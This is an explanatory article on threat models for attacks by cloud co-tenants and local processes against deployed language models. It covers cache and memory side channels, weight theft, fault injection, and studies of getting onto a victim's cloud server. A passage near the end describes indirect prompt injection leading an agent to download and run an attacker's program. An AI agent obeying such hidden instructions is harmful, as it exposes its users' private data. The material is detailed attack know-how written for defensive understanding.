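# Threat models for malicious co-tenants and local processes against cloud and on-device deployments of AI models

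## What a threat model states, and how a model runs on a shared machine

Threat models for malicious co-tenants and local processes describe how other software on the same machine could attack an AI model in use. A co-tenant is another customer whose workload runs on the same physical server as the victim's, or in the same model service. A local process is a program running on the same personal computer, phone or workstation as the model. Both already run there with ordinary permission, so the attacker doesn't have to break in from outside. The attacker wants to read other people's prompts or the replies, obtain the model's parameters, or make the model slow or unreliable, all of which the operating system or cloud provider is supposed to prevent.

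Cryptographers met this problem earlier with the AES cipher. Some fast versions of AES read precomputed tables, and another program on the same machine can work out the secret key by learning which entries the cipher reads. Language models also read tables at positions that depend on the user's words. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to models that people run on their own computers.

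### The parts of a threat model

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for the engineers who set Internet standards, defines a threat model by the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have against some resource. A threat model identifies the threats of concern and rules others out of scope. The paper's Internet threat model assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network and that the computers at either end have not been compromised. A hostile program running on the same machine as an AI model undermines the second assumption. Encrypting messages on their way to the server does not protect against such a program on the server itself.

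A threat model needs more than a list of the attacker's capabilities. *Automated Attacker Synthesis for Distributed Protocols* (2020) adds the attacker's goals, and argues that it is hard to state either without also describing the victim and the environment. For attacks on a shared machine, eight parts are enough. The right-hand column of the table fills them in from *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs a local model's replies from traces in the processor's caches.

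| Part | What it states | Entry in Weiss and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What deserves protection | The text that the model generates |
| Victim | Who holds the asset, and in what set-up | A person running a model on a personal device |
| Attacker | Who attacks, and from where | An ordinary application on the same device, such as an editor plugin |
| Goal | What counts as success | Reconstructing the text, or inferring sensitive facts from it |
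| Capabilities | What the attacker can do | Run unprivileged code, time memory accesses, send prompts to the model and read the answers |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows beforehand or can find out | Which software library turns token numbers into text; the model's family and version do not matter |
| Platform assumptions | What must be true of the machine | Two hardware threads per core, library code shared between programs, a model server that keeps running |
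| Exclusions | What the attacker does without | Administrator rights, GPU memory, any data memory in common with the victim |

The attacker in the table sends prompts for profiling, which means first collecting measurements for known inputs or outputs to learn how to interpret later measurements. It is also easy to leave unstated the assumption of nominal operating conditions, meaning that the victim's system runs under a typical load and in its usual configuration.

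NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, provides a standard vocabulary for attackers' goals and knowledge. It distinguishes between an availability breakdown, in which users cannot get timely service, an integrity violation, in which the system misperforms to the attacker's advantage, and a privacy compromise, in which restricted information leaks. It grades knowledge from white-box (the attacker knows everything about the system) to black-box (the attacker has little beyond the normal interface). The taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning itself and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, so most of the attacks it lists do not carry over to co-tenants and local processes, although its terms do.

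### A conditional result

An experiment that demonstrates an attack supports a statement of this form, where each A is an assumption and G is the attacker's goal:

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⟹ G

If A₂ is false on some machine, the statement is still true, but the machine's owner can't use it to determine whether an attacker can reach G there. The attack may fail or work with lower accuracy, and a different attack with weaker requirements may still reach G.

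Gao and colleagues' threat model requires different conditions from the one in the table. Their attacker also wants the text of a local model's conversations but never sends the model a prompt. Instead, the attacker's program must be able to read the model file or rely on the operating system to merge identical blocks of memory, and one early step of the computation must run on the main processor. If the owner turns off the feature that lets two hardware threads share a core, this removes a condition that Weiss and colleagues' attack depends on, but every condition that Gao and colleagues list still holds. Blocking other programs' access to the model file and disabling memory merging would undermine Gao and colleagues' attack but not Weiss and colleagues'. Each precaution addresses only one of the two published attacks, so neither is enough to show that the conversation is safe.

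Defenders can turn the implication round. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (2022), on the phone protocols that warned people of contact with an infected person, lists the precise patterns P₁ to Pₙ by which an attacker could violate a security property. The property holds if none of them can occur:

¬P₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Pₙ ⟹ the property holds

An operator can more easily check whether one narrow pattern is impossible than whether a broad threat model has overlooked something. The same work criticizes researchers for too often treating threat models as realistic only if they can prove security or repair the system under them. Researchers demonstrating attacks are presumably tempted to choose settings in which the attack succeeds. Stating an assumption does not show that it holds, and *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*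 (2024) notes that this can be hard to judge for software already in use. Judging it for a language model requires knowing which part of the machine does which part of the work.

### One request through a language model

Suppose a doctor pastes in some notes and asks for a referral letter. In the first step, tokenization, the serving software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026) report in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* that common serving software does this on the central processor (CPU), though their own tokenizer runs on the graphics processor (GPU).

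A neural network computes with vectors, so each token number must next become one. This is the embedding lookup. The model holds a large table W with one row per vocabulary entry, and token number tᵢ selects a row:

Eᵢ = W[tᵢ]

Software performs the embedding step by fetching the token's row from a matrix. The step is formally a matrix multiplication, but the token's vector contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so the result is just that row. According to Gao and colleagues, the mainstream frameworks for running models locally do this lookup on the CPU by default, even when a GPU handles the remaining layers. On a GPU server, the GPU normally does the lookup.

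The model then begins prefill, in which it reads all N prompt tokens at once and computes a probability for every possible next token, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ) with n = N. The software draws the first output token from that distribution. In the decode phase, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each new token goes back through the embedding lookup as input to the next pass, until an end marker or a length limit stops the process. Prefill makes heavy use of the GPU's arithmetic units, while decode, as *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) explains, usually waits on memory.

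For every token, the model's layers compute intermediate results called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. The KV cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them on each pass. *DeServe* (2025) gives the cache's size as 1.25 GB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in Llama 3 70B, or about 0.3 MB per token. A server can also keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text, which is called prefix caching.

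Prefix caching reduces prefill work but not tokenization, because the server needs the token numbers before it can search the cache. Siavashi and colleagues measured the effect with a 130,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Tokenization took 2% of the median wait for the first output token when the cache was empty, and 67% when it already held most of the prompt.

The last step reverses the first, using another table on the CPU to map each output number back to its piece of text. Software that streams replies does this immediately after each token. The CPU therefore handles the user's words at the start and end of a request, even when the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic.

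The CPU also schedules requests and launches work on the GPU at least once for every generated token, as *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes. If another program delays the CPU, the GPU sits idle, and *Blink* (2026) points out that this delay adds directly to the time between tokens.

### The machine and its boundaries

A process is a running program. The operating system gives it a private set of memory addresses and translates them into physical memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4 KB, so two processes can use the same address and reach different pages. The system can also map one physical block into several processes, creating a shared page. It routinely does this for the code of common software libraries to avoid storing duplicate copies.

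A user account determines which files a process may open and which other processes it may inspect or stop. Programs that one person starts on a laptop normally run under the same account, so this boundary often does not separate them. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, but all containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor creates virtual machines and divides the physical machine among them. Processes, accounts, containers and virtual machines are all isolation boundaries, which are mechanisms meant to keep two workloads apart. The host is the operating system or hypervisor that controls the physical machine, and an attacker who controls the host does not need subtler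 methods to get past these boundaries.

These boundaries control which data a program may read or change. They have much less effect on how fast it runs, which depends on hardware that the workloads share. A CPU contains several cores, each able to run programs independently. Fetching data from main memory takes about ten times as long as fetching it from a cache, a small store on the chip that holds recently used data. Usually, each core has its own level-1 and level-2 caches, and all cores share a larger last-level cache. Many processors also offer simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which two hardware threads run on one core and share even its innermost caches.

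A GPU has many more arithmetic units than a CPU, each simpler, and has its own caches. On servers it also has its own memory, while on some laptops and phones it shares memory with the CPU. Cloud providers can assign a whole GPU to one customer or split it among several.

Co-residency means that attacker and victim share a given piece of this hardware, so the term is precise only when that piece is named. Two workloads can be co-resident on a server without sharing a core. When both need the same resource at the same time, the result is contention, a measurable slowdown that requires no shared data. Siavashi and colleagues measured contention from a non-malicious document-search workload running beside two CPU tokenizers on a 96-thread machine. Tokenization took 1.6 and 2.3 times as long. With both workloads confined to four cores, the factors rose to 27.4 and 12.2.

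### Observing, corrupting and exploiting a flaw

An attacker who only observes uses a side channel, which is an unintended effect of a computation, such as its timing, from which an observer can infer secret data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) emphasises that such attacks need no software vulnerability. Even a program without errors can leak, so a defender has to change how the program uses the hardware or what its neighbours share with it. When two cooperating programs deliberately use the same kind of effect to communicate, it is called a covert channel. A working covert channel proves that a signal can cross the boundary between programs, but not that a victim who isn't cooperating leaks any data.

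In a corruption attack, the attacker induces a fault, for instance by flipping a stored bit, and the model then computes with the wrong number. For threat modelling, it is better to separate fault injection from side-channel attacks, although Mohammadi and colleagues class it as an active form of them. A fault mainly endangers the integrity of the model's answers, and the attacker must be able to disturb the victim's hardware, whereas an eavesdropper needs only a good enough measurement.

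Exploiting a software flaw means using a mistake in a program that should enforce a boundary, such as a GPU driver, a hypervisor or the model server. A successful attacker can get the data directly, with no noisy measurements to interpret. The most important assumption about the platform is then often that it runs a vulnerable software version, which stops being true once the owner installs the patch.

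### A clinic's assistant on a laptop and on a rented server

A small clinic uses an assistant to summarise consultations and draft letters. The asset is the patients' information, which appears in the prompts and replies and, in another form, in the KV cache.

On a doctor's laptop, the assistant runs under Ollama, a tool for downloading and running models. Ollama's server relies on llama.cpp, an open-source program. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes llama.cpp as loading the model's weights, managing memory and doing the computation for each token. The program sends operations to the GPU if the laptop has a usable one and otherwise spreads them over several CPU threads, as *Challenging GPU Dominance* (2025) shows. Debian's manual for llama.cpp lists a setting for the number of layers to keep in GPU memory, which defaults to "auto".

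The clinic's notes application reaches the server at a localhost address, which only programs on the same machine can use. Ollama listens on port 11434 by default, and any local process can send prompts to that port. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) reports that all data stays on the server's host machine, which is why the clinic chose this arrangement. A free document converter that the doctor installed last month runs under the same user account as the assistant.

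In the other deployment, the clinic rents a virtual machine with a fixed allocation of 4 GPUs and 8 CPU cores, which Chung and colleagues give as an example of what cloud customers request. It runs the same assistant on vLLM, a widely used serving engine. According to vLLM's documentation, a deployment with four GPUs uses six processes: one that receives requests and prepares the input, one that schedules work and manages the KV cache, and a worker for each GPU. The weights and the KV cache are in GPU memory, while tokenization and the conversion back to text run on the eight CPU cores. Other customers, whom the clinic does not know and did not choose, have virtual machines on the same physical server, under the same hypervisor.

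## Who the victim and the attacker are

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two roles separately for personal machines and the cloud. On a personal machine, the victim is the process that handles a user's requests, and the attacker is malware or another malicious process on the same machine. In the cloud, the victim is a virtual machine that answers queries, and the attacker is a co-tenant on the same physical server. Both attackers want the text that users enter and the replies they receive, such as a medication history or a revised email. The paper concerns mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, but the role definitions would fit any language model.

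On the clinic's laptop, the victim is Ollama's server process, and the free document converter could be the malware that attacks it. On the rented server, the victim is the clinic's virtual machine, and the attacker could be any other customer sharing the server.

The attack happens in a process or virtual machine, but it harms the doctor who typed the prompt and the patients the prompt describes, who may not know that the clinic uses a language model. One server process can handle requests from many people, so an attacker who learns to interpret its activity may be able to eavesdrop on all of them.

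The local definition has better experimental support than the cloud one. Ding and colleagues ran their experiments on lab hardware with a 12-core AMD processor and one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. They assume that attacker and victim share a software library in memory. Two processes often do, but two virtual machines normally load separate copies and share them only if the hypervisor merges identical pages. The experiments don't establish whether a co-tenant on a real cloud server would have the same conditions as the malware in the lab.

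### Where other researchers place the attacker

In Gao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a developer who hides spying code in an ordinary application. They argue that the application could safely be sold in an app store such as Microsoft's, because it performs only legitimate operations and doesn't tamper with the model's software. Weiss and colleagues' editor plugin also passes for ordinary software. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, consider a server with several GPUs, where the attacker has one and the victim another.

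| Attacker | Victim | Boundary between them | Contact with the victim's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or co-tenant (Ding and colleagues) | User of a mixture-of-experts model | Process or virtual machine | Queries it, or a substitute copy, beforehand |
| App-store program (Gao and colleagues) | Person using a model on their own computer | Process | None |
| Editor plugin or desktop application (Weiss and colleagues) | Anyone using a long-running local model server | Process | Sends prompts beforehand, then only listens |
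| Tenant on another GPU (Song and colleagues) | User of a model on a neighbouring GPU | Process, container or user account | None |

The word "tenant" covers different degrees of separation. Ding and colleagues' tenants are cloud customers with separate virtual machines, while Song and colleagues' are separate processes, containers or user accounts that share one operating-system kernel. A result about tenants who share a kernel does not automatically apply to the clinic's rented virtual machine, even if a neighbour uses another GPU in the same server.

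### What the attacker is after

An attacker can harm users, who own the prompts and replies, without recovering the words. Song and colleagues describe an attacker who learns only how long a reply is and, with some models, whether the model refused to answer. A refusal can reveal that someone submitted a request the model treated as breaking its rules.

Weights are the operator's asset. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) treats the model provider as the victim because it has spent months of work and millions of dollars on training, and a thief could run the finished model at little cost. The paper also explains that weights are in one respect an easier target than text, because a prompt passes through the machine once, while the same weights stay in GPU memory through millions of requests. An attacker can therefore observe the weights repeatedly and combine partial captures.

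The model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) can be secret too. Jain and colleagues point out that serving software stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker with a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape it has.

Operators may also want to protect the system prompt, the instructions they place before every user's text. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted system prompts by timing a KV cache shared between users. Even if the clinic runs a model whose weights anyone can download, its system prompt may be secret.

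Correct output is an asset even when nothing is confidential. The attacker in *GPUHammer* (2025) tampers with a victim's data in GPU memory without needing to learn anything from it. If the tampering changes the model's answers, the operator's service becomes unreliable, and a patient may get a referral letter containing a mistake. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists other tenants, cluster administrators and cloud providers as parties who might steal information about a model or influence its results.

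### Several victims on one machine

Model weights and user prompts often have different owners who don't trust each other. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes a service with two competing goals: keeping the provider's weights from the user and keeping the user's prompt from the provider. In the threat model of *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), both the cloud provider and the client are "honest-but-curious". They follow the agreed procedure but try to learn what they can from the data they receive. Each is therefore both a victim and an attacker, depending on the asset.

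*Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a third party by separating the model's owner from the cloud provider. The user has to give the prompt to software that might leak it, and the owner has to run the weights on someone else's machine. *Tyche* puts one isolated area inside another. The inner area hides the weights from the user and the cloud provider, while the outer one limits where the software inside can send data, so it can't leak the prompt. In a test with a language model, this arrangement ran 2% slower than ordinary Linux.

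Protecting one of these parties may not protect the others. An operator can fully hide its weights from customers while leaving customers' prompts exposed to a co-tenant. A claim that a deployment is secure against co-tenants is incomplete unless it specifies which asset is protected and who owns it.

### How much privilege the attacker has

The least privileged attacker can't run any code on the victim's machine. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) models this attacker as a client that has a valid login and can use only the model server's published interface. Under the definition used here, this client is a co-tenant if it shares a model service with the victim, even if it connects from another country.

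An attacker who can run a program has more options, because the program can time its own memory accesses and compete for hardware. Those options also depend on the user account the program runs under. Ibrahim and colleagues consider a local attacker that runs under the same account as the model server, as browser extensions and editor plugins usually do. This attacker can look for prompts in that account's files and in the server's memory. A program under another account starts with fewer permissions, but Song and colleagues' timing channel also worked across accounts.

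Administrator rights are the next level up. A cloud co-tenant is often the administrator of their own virtual machine and can install any software there, but has no rights over the victim's. For co-tenants, the relevant privilege is therefore what the attacker is allowed to do on the victim's side of the boundary or to the shared hardware.

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as an ordinary permission. Ding and colleagues' GPU attack reads performance counters, which record how much work the GPU is doing, using a tool that they say does not require administrator rights. On the machines that Song and colleagues used, the default policy reserved these counters for administrators. Whether the attacker needs special rights therefore depends on the machine, so a threat model should name the permission instead of calling the attacker "unprivileged".

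### What the attacker does

A passive attacker sends nothing to the victim's model. Gao and colleagues see this as an advantage because malicious requests could be visible to the service. A passive attacker may still act on the shared hardware. Gao and colleagues' program repeatedly removes data from the processor's cache to see whether the model loads it again, and Song and colleagues' attacker may have to put extra load on the server's memory to make the signal detectable. An operator who looks only at the model server's request log will miss this activity, but one who monitors resource use might notice it.

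Other attackers profile the model by querying it. Weiss and colleagues' program can do this in roughly six minutes, with about 250 requests that ask the model to repeat chosen words. To look less suspicious, it can instead send about 7,650 ordinary questions over three hours, with similar accuracy. The program must query the same server it will later spy on, because the measurements depend on where that running process has put its table of tokens in memory. If the owner restarts the server, the attacker must repeat the profiling.

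Ding and colleagues' preparation depends instead on which subnetworks the model selects for each token. This does not change with the platform, so the attacker can prepare on a substitute copy running elsewhere. For the attack that infers facts from a user's input, processing the 10,000 prompts takes about an hour. But the attacker must record the selected subnetworks from inside the model's code, which seems to require a copy of the model unless the attacker controls the victim's process. The attack is therefore most plausible against models that anyone can download.

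The attacker in *GPUHammer* can corrupt memory with only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU, but the victim's data must be in the same memory bank (a section of the memory chip) as the attacker's. This can happen, for example, when users take turns on a GPU. A threat model needs separate entries for privilege and activity because an attacker with only user-level privilege can carry out a very active and potentially destructive attack.

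Collusion requires a second malicious program on the victim's side. In Song and colleagues' covert channel, this program deliberately varies its data transfers, and the attacker on the other GPU reads the pattern as bits. At their rate of 20 bits per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about 13 seconds to send. The sending program must already have the key, and the channel lets it send the key out if the operator has blocked the usual routes, such as a network connection.

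### Attackers with similar goals in other positions

A network eavesdropper also wants prompts and replies but observes them in transit. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called Whisper Leak, which infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. This attacker doesn't need to run anything on the server but needs traffic to observe. When the doctor's notes application uses a model on the same laptop, no packets leave the machine, but a hostile local process could still spy on the model.

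Jain and colleagues use "co-tenant" more broadly, to include a customer whose virtual machine reaches the victim's hardware over an internal management network without being on the same physical server. Here, that customer counts as a network attacker unless the two also share a server or a model service. The distinction affects the defence because dividing the network properly can stop a network attacker, but an attacker on the same processor or GPU doesn't need the network.

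A co-tenant can attack from anywhere but must share hardware with the victim, while an attacker with a probe needs physical access to the device but no software on it. Alhalawani and colleagues held a small magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, and recorded the electromagnetic signals from its processor while a small language model ran. With 97.2% accuracy, they identified which of 50 medical and privacy-related keywords the model was producing, although they had fixed the processor's speed to get a stable signal. Separating processes or user accounts does not weaken the signal. Physical access is easier to get to a computer in a waiting room than to a server in a locked data centre.

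When a company installs a model on someone's device, the device's owner may try to extract it. The owner is then the attacker and the company is the victim. *MirageNet* (2026) assumes that a model thief has full access to everything on the device outside a secure environment. An owner with administrator rights has much the same access and can copy an unprotected model. Ordinary barriers between processes don't protect the model, because the owner controls the operating system that enforces them.

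A malicious cloud operator has the same advantage over its customers, since it controls the host. The usual defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware designed to keep even the operator from reading what runs inside. Researchers make different assumptions about how hostile the operator is. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* assumes that the operator follows the agreed procedure. Ghosn and colleagues allow the operator to run arbitrary attack code but exclude physical attacks on the memory. *SpliTEE* assumes that nobody can eavesdrop on a computation inside the TEE, which rules out the side channels a co-tenant would rely on. A defence designed against the operator may therefore leave attacks by a co-tenant unaddressed, even though the operator is the more powerful attacker.

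### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the clinic replaces its laptops with one workstation whose model server all the doctors use. A curious colleague with an account on the workstation is a local attacker, because they can run programs there, and also a co-tenant, because they share a model service with the victim. Weiss and colleagues explicitly include workstations with several local clients in their threat model, where the attacker reconstructs replies meant for other users.

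A coworker who can only send requests from another computer has much less access, but that may be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one logged-in client restore another client's saved conversation, and it worked in all 200 of their trials. Ding and colleagues found that some of their measurements became less accurate when other users ran the same model at the same time, so innocent coworkers who share the workstation can be both victims and sources of noise.

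A customer who uploads a model to a hosting platform can also be either the victim or the attacker. Someone may try to steal the customer's weights, as in Jain and colleagues' scenario, or the customer may attack the platform through the model file, which the platform's software has to open. Ibrahim and colleagues treat a malicious model provider as a separate attacker, who runs no process on the machine and acts only through a crafted file. They tested this threat on software for personal computers by feeding test files to the program that reads GGUF, llama.cpp's model format. In more than 12 million attempts over 24 hours, they saw no crashes and no malformed file that loaded successfully.

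That result is reassuring for one file reader, but a platform may accept more than a file of weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists malicious loading programs and altered tokenizers among supply-chain attacks on models. If the platform runs a customer's loading program, the customer has code on the machine and is a full co-tenant. If it accepts only weights, the customer must first exploit a flaw in the platform's own software to run code there.

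The victim can be an AI agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks with files and other tools. Weiss and colleagues demonstrated their attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers. Such agents run for long periods and may handle private messages and passwords, so their replies are more valuable to an eavesdropper than those of a chatbot used occasionally.

An agent can also run the attacker's program. The supply-chain survey describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an application later includes in a prompt. If those instructions lead the agent to download and run a program, that program becomes a local process alongside the model without the user choosing to install it. Its privileges depend on what the agent lets it do. If it can read the agent's conversation but cannot use the network,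 it could be the sender in a covert channel.

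## How the attacker comes to share the victim's machine

Most papers on these attacks assume that the attacker already shares the victim's machine. *NVBleed* (2025), which demonstrates spying on traffic between GPUs, assumes that the attacker and victim are customers on the same server and cites earlier placement studies to justify this. Song and colleagues also assume a shared machine. A real attacker has to get onto that machine first. In a cloud, a program called the scheduler assigns each new workload to a server, and customers normally can't see who else is there. On a laptop, the attacker needs the owner to run a program.

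### Degrees of co-residency

What the attacker can observe depends on which component the two share.

| Attacker and victim share | What the attacker can measure | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A core | Use of the innermost caches, through SMT | Which parts of memory the victim has just used, in fine detail |
| A processor | Use of the last-level cache | Similar information, with more interference from other programs |
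| A memory controller, the circuit that handles traffic to main memory | Delays in the attacker's own memory reads | When a model is generating a reply, and for how long |
| A GPU | Competition for the GPU's caches and arithmetic units | Characteristics of the victim's workload |
| Only a server | Congestion on the links between its GPUs, or between a GPU and the processor | The volume and timing of the victim's data transfers |

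Researchers had mostly demonstrated last-level cache attacks on laboratory machines, without the noise that many other tenants create in a cloud. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) showed that the attacks can work there too. The survey *Memory Under Siege* (2025) describes leaks through shared caches on cloud GPUs and through congestion on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the server.

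How much a victim's activity slows the attacker's memory reads can depend heavily on which hardware they share. In Song and colleagues' tests, the attacker's reads took hundreds of nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same memory controller, but changed by less than one nanosecond when the victim used a different controller in the same server.

### The chance of landing beside a victim at random

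Suppose a scheduler places each new workload on one of H servers at random, and v of those servers hold the victim's workloads. One attacker instance (a rented virtual machine or container) misses them all with probability 1 − v/H. If the attacker launches a instances independently, the chance that at least one lands beside the victim is

P = 1 − (1 − v/H)ᵃ

With H = 1,000, v = 10 and a = 100, P is about 63%. If the victim occupies only one server, the same 100 instances give a chance of about 10%. An attacker who would accept any of several hundred clinics as a victim has a much larger v, and so needs fewer instances for the same chance of success than one pursuing a single clinic.

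P measures only the chance that the attacker shares the victim's server. Suppose every server has two memory controllers, the scheduler assigns tenants to them at random, and the attack works only if the attacker and victim share one. Each attacker instance is then half as likely to be placed where the attack can work, and the probability that at least one is falls from 63% to 39%.

In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used the formula as a benchmark for secure placement. They set H, the number of servers, at 1,000, although the smallest reported Amazon data centres had about 50,000, and assumed that a server never fills up. Both choices raise the attacker's estimated chance of sharing a server with the victim, so a real scheduler that does worse than this benchmark is a cause for concern.

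### What the placement studies found

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues studied Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines. They found that a machine's internal network address revealed its size and its zone within the cloud, so an attacker could request the same size and zone as the victim. They then launched their own victim machine and, within about five minutes, 20 attacker machines. In 12 of 30 attempts, EC2 placed an attacker machine on the same physical server as the victim.

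If EC2 had placed instances at random among 1,000 servers, an attacker launching 20 instances would have had a 2% chance of landing one on the victim's machine. The observed rate was 40%, which random placement would produce with only about 40 servers. This fits the paper's finding that EC2 tended to assign new instances to the same small group of machines.

This tendency also limited an attacker who kept launching instances. Over 18 days, 1,785 instances landed on only 78 different machines. They shared a machine with 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%, and the first 510 instances accounted for 90% of those 141.

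Varadarajan and colleagues repeated the exercise between December 2014 and February 2015 on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure. They rented 10 to 30 small virtual machines from each of two accounts and completed at least 190 runs per cloud. On Azure, when ten attacker and ten victim machines launched together, at least one attacker shared a server with a victim in nearly every run, against a benchmark of 10%. On EC2, machines launched at the same moment never shared a server. But when 20 attackers launched five minutes after 20 victims, at least one pair shared a server in 88% of runs, against a benchmark of 33%. Individual runs cost between $0.14 and about $8. The percentages are rough because each configuration had at most nine runs.

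Providers design schedulers for speed, low cost and reliability, so schedulers don't place workloads at random. A scheduler may pack workloads tightly to use fewer machines, or choose a server that already has a copy of the customer's disk image. Both practices concentrate new workloads on a few servers, which can help an attacker. Spreading workloads out protects customers against hardware failure and can also keep an attacker off a victim's server. Launching more instances doesn't always help the attacker. On Azure, ten attacker instances were almost twice as likely as thirty to succeed against ten victim instances launched some hours earlier, possibly because Azure grouped requests of the same size.

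Customers can also influence placement by stating preferences. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, first rules out unsuitable servers and then scores the rest. *REPTTACK* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an attacker copy the victim's likely preferences to steer the scheduler towards the same servers. In a simulation of 100 servers and on a 40-server Kubernetes test cluster, a single attacker instance landed on the victim's server in at most about half of attempts, and using five instances raised this to up to 80%. Moving workloads between servers made the attack more likely to succeed when the moves still followed the preferences, because the attacker and victim had more chances to be placed together.

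This attack works only if the attacker guesses the victim's preferences well and the provider lets customers set them. Fang and colleagues did not test it on a commercial cloud, but their filtering argument applies to the clinic. The clinic's request for four GPUs rules out every server without them, so H is smaller than the size of the data centre suggests.

### Serverless platforms

On a serverless platform, the customer uploads a small program, and the provider starts and stops copies of it as requests arrive. The customer has even less control over which server runs the program than with a virtual machine, but can launch many copies cheaply. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator of such platforms, models an attacker who can't see where copies are placed but can keep trying, and who succeeds if they ever share a server with the victim.

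Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, tested whether an attacker on Google Cloud Run could share servers with a victim by launching many instances. They targeted two victim accounts in each of three American data centres. Launching 4,800 instances without regard to the scheduler failed to put the attacker on any of the victim's servers in four of the six cases, because Cloud Run prefers a different set of servers for each account. In the other two, the attacker's and victim's sets overlapped by chance, and the attacker shared servers with 81% and 100% of the victim's instances.

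When the team then imitated a service under heavy demand, Cloud Run spread their instances onto additional servers. In all six cases, they shared servers with between 61% and 100% of the victim's instances. In the largest data centre, where they had observed at least 1,702 servers, they occupied 904 at once for an estimated $23. The scheduler therefore protected victims far better than random placement against a naive attacker, but poorly against one who had studied it.

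Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Azure Functions. Using 64 separate applications, their attacker ran functions on 230 machines on average and shared a machine with the victim in all five attempts. The experiments cost less than $25 in total, including the preparation. Five attempts in one region are a small sample, but they suggest that a provider can't rely on the size of its data centre to prevent the attack. Fully random placement doesn't solve the problem either. In simulations, an attacker with enough functions could spread them across the servers, as the formula predicts.

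### Recognising the victim's server

An attacker who has launched hundreds of instances still needs to know which of them, if any, shares a server with the victim. In 2009, an attacker on EC2 could check this with two network tests. Traffic to each instance passed through a management system on the same server, so the attacker could compare the address of the victim's management system with that of their own. The attacker could also measure round-trip time, which had a median of 0.24 milliseconds between instances on the same server and at least 0.44 between instances on different servers. Providers later gave each customer a private network, which defeated both tests.

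Varadarajan and colleagues instead used contention to test whether two virtual machines share a server. One virtual machine performs operations that briefly block the connection to main memory, and the other checks whether its own memory accesses slow down. This works even if the two run on different processors in the server. An attacker who doesn't control the victim's virtual machine can time replies from the victim's public website. In a test on EC2, the average reply took 4.66 milliseconds normally and 10.6 milliseconds while the neighbour was creating contention.

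To run this test, the attacker must be able to send requests to the victim, which the clinic's private assistant may not allow. It also works best when only a few servers share the requests. With nine web servers behind one address, the slowdown was too small to be useful.

The Cloud Run study relied on a fingerprint of the server. A processor counts clock ticks from the moment the server starts. If c is the count, f the number of ticks per second and T the current time, the server started at

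T₀ = T − c/f

Two containers that calculate the same start time on the same model of processor are almost certainly on one server. In Cloud Run's newer environment, which is based on virtual machines, the researchers had to use the exact value of f as the fingerprint. This was less precise, because on average two servers shared the same value.

In the serverless experiments, the researchers also controlled the victim's account and ran the fingerprinting program on both sides. A real victim wouldn't run that program, so the high success rates measure only whether the attacker gets onto the victim's server. The attacker would still have to find the right server among hundreds. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud vendors doubt whether attackers can get onto a victim's server and overcome the noise. The paper develops techniques for each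 step and demonstrates a leak between tenants on the public Cloud Run service, which makes those doubts harder to defend for ordinary processors.

### GPU clouds and shared FPGAs

These placement studies all concern general cloud computing, so they give no success rate for GPU servers. *NVBleed* does show that a spy and a victim can share a GPU server on a commercial cloud. In its Google Cloud experiment, the victim's virtual machine had two of a server's GPUs and the spy's had two others. The spy could observe traffic patterns through a counter on one of its own GPUs. But the experiment began with both virtual machines already on the same server. *NVBleed* assumes an attacker could achieve this because attacks have succeeded on Cloud Run, where an attacker can start hundreds of small containers for a few dollars.

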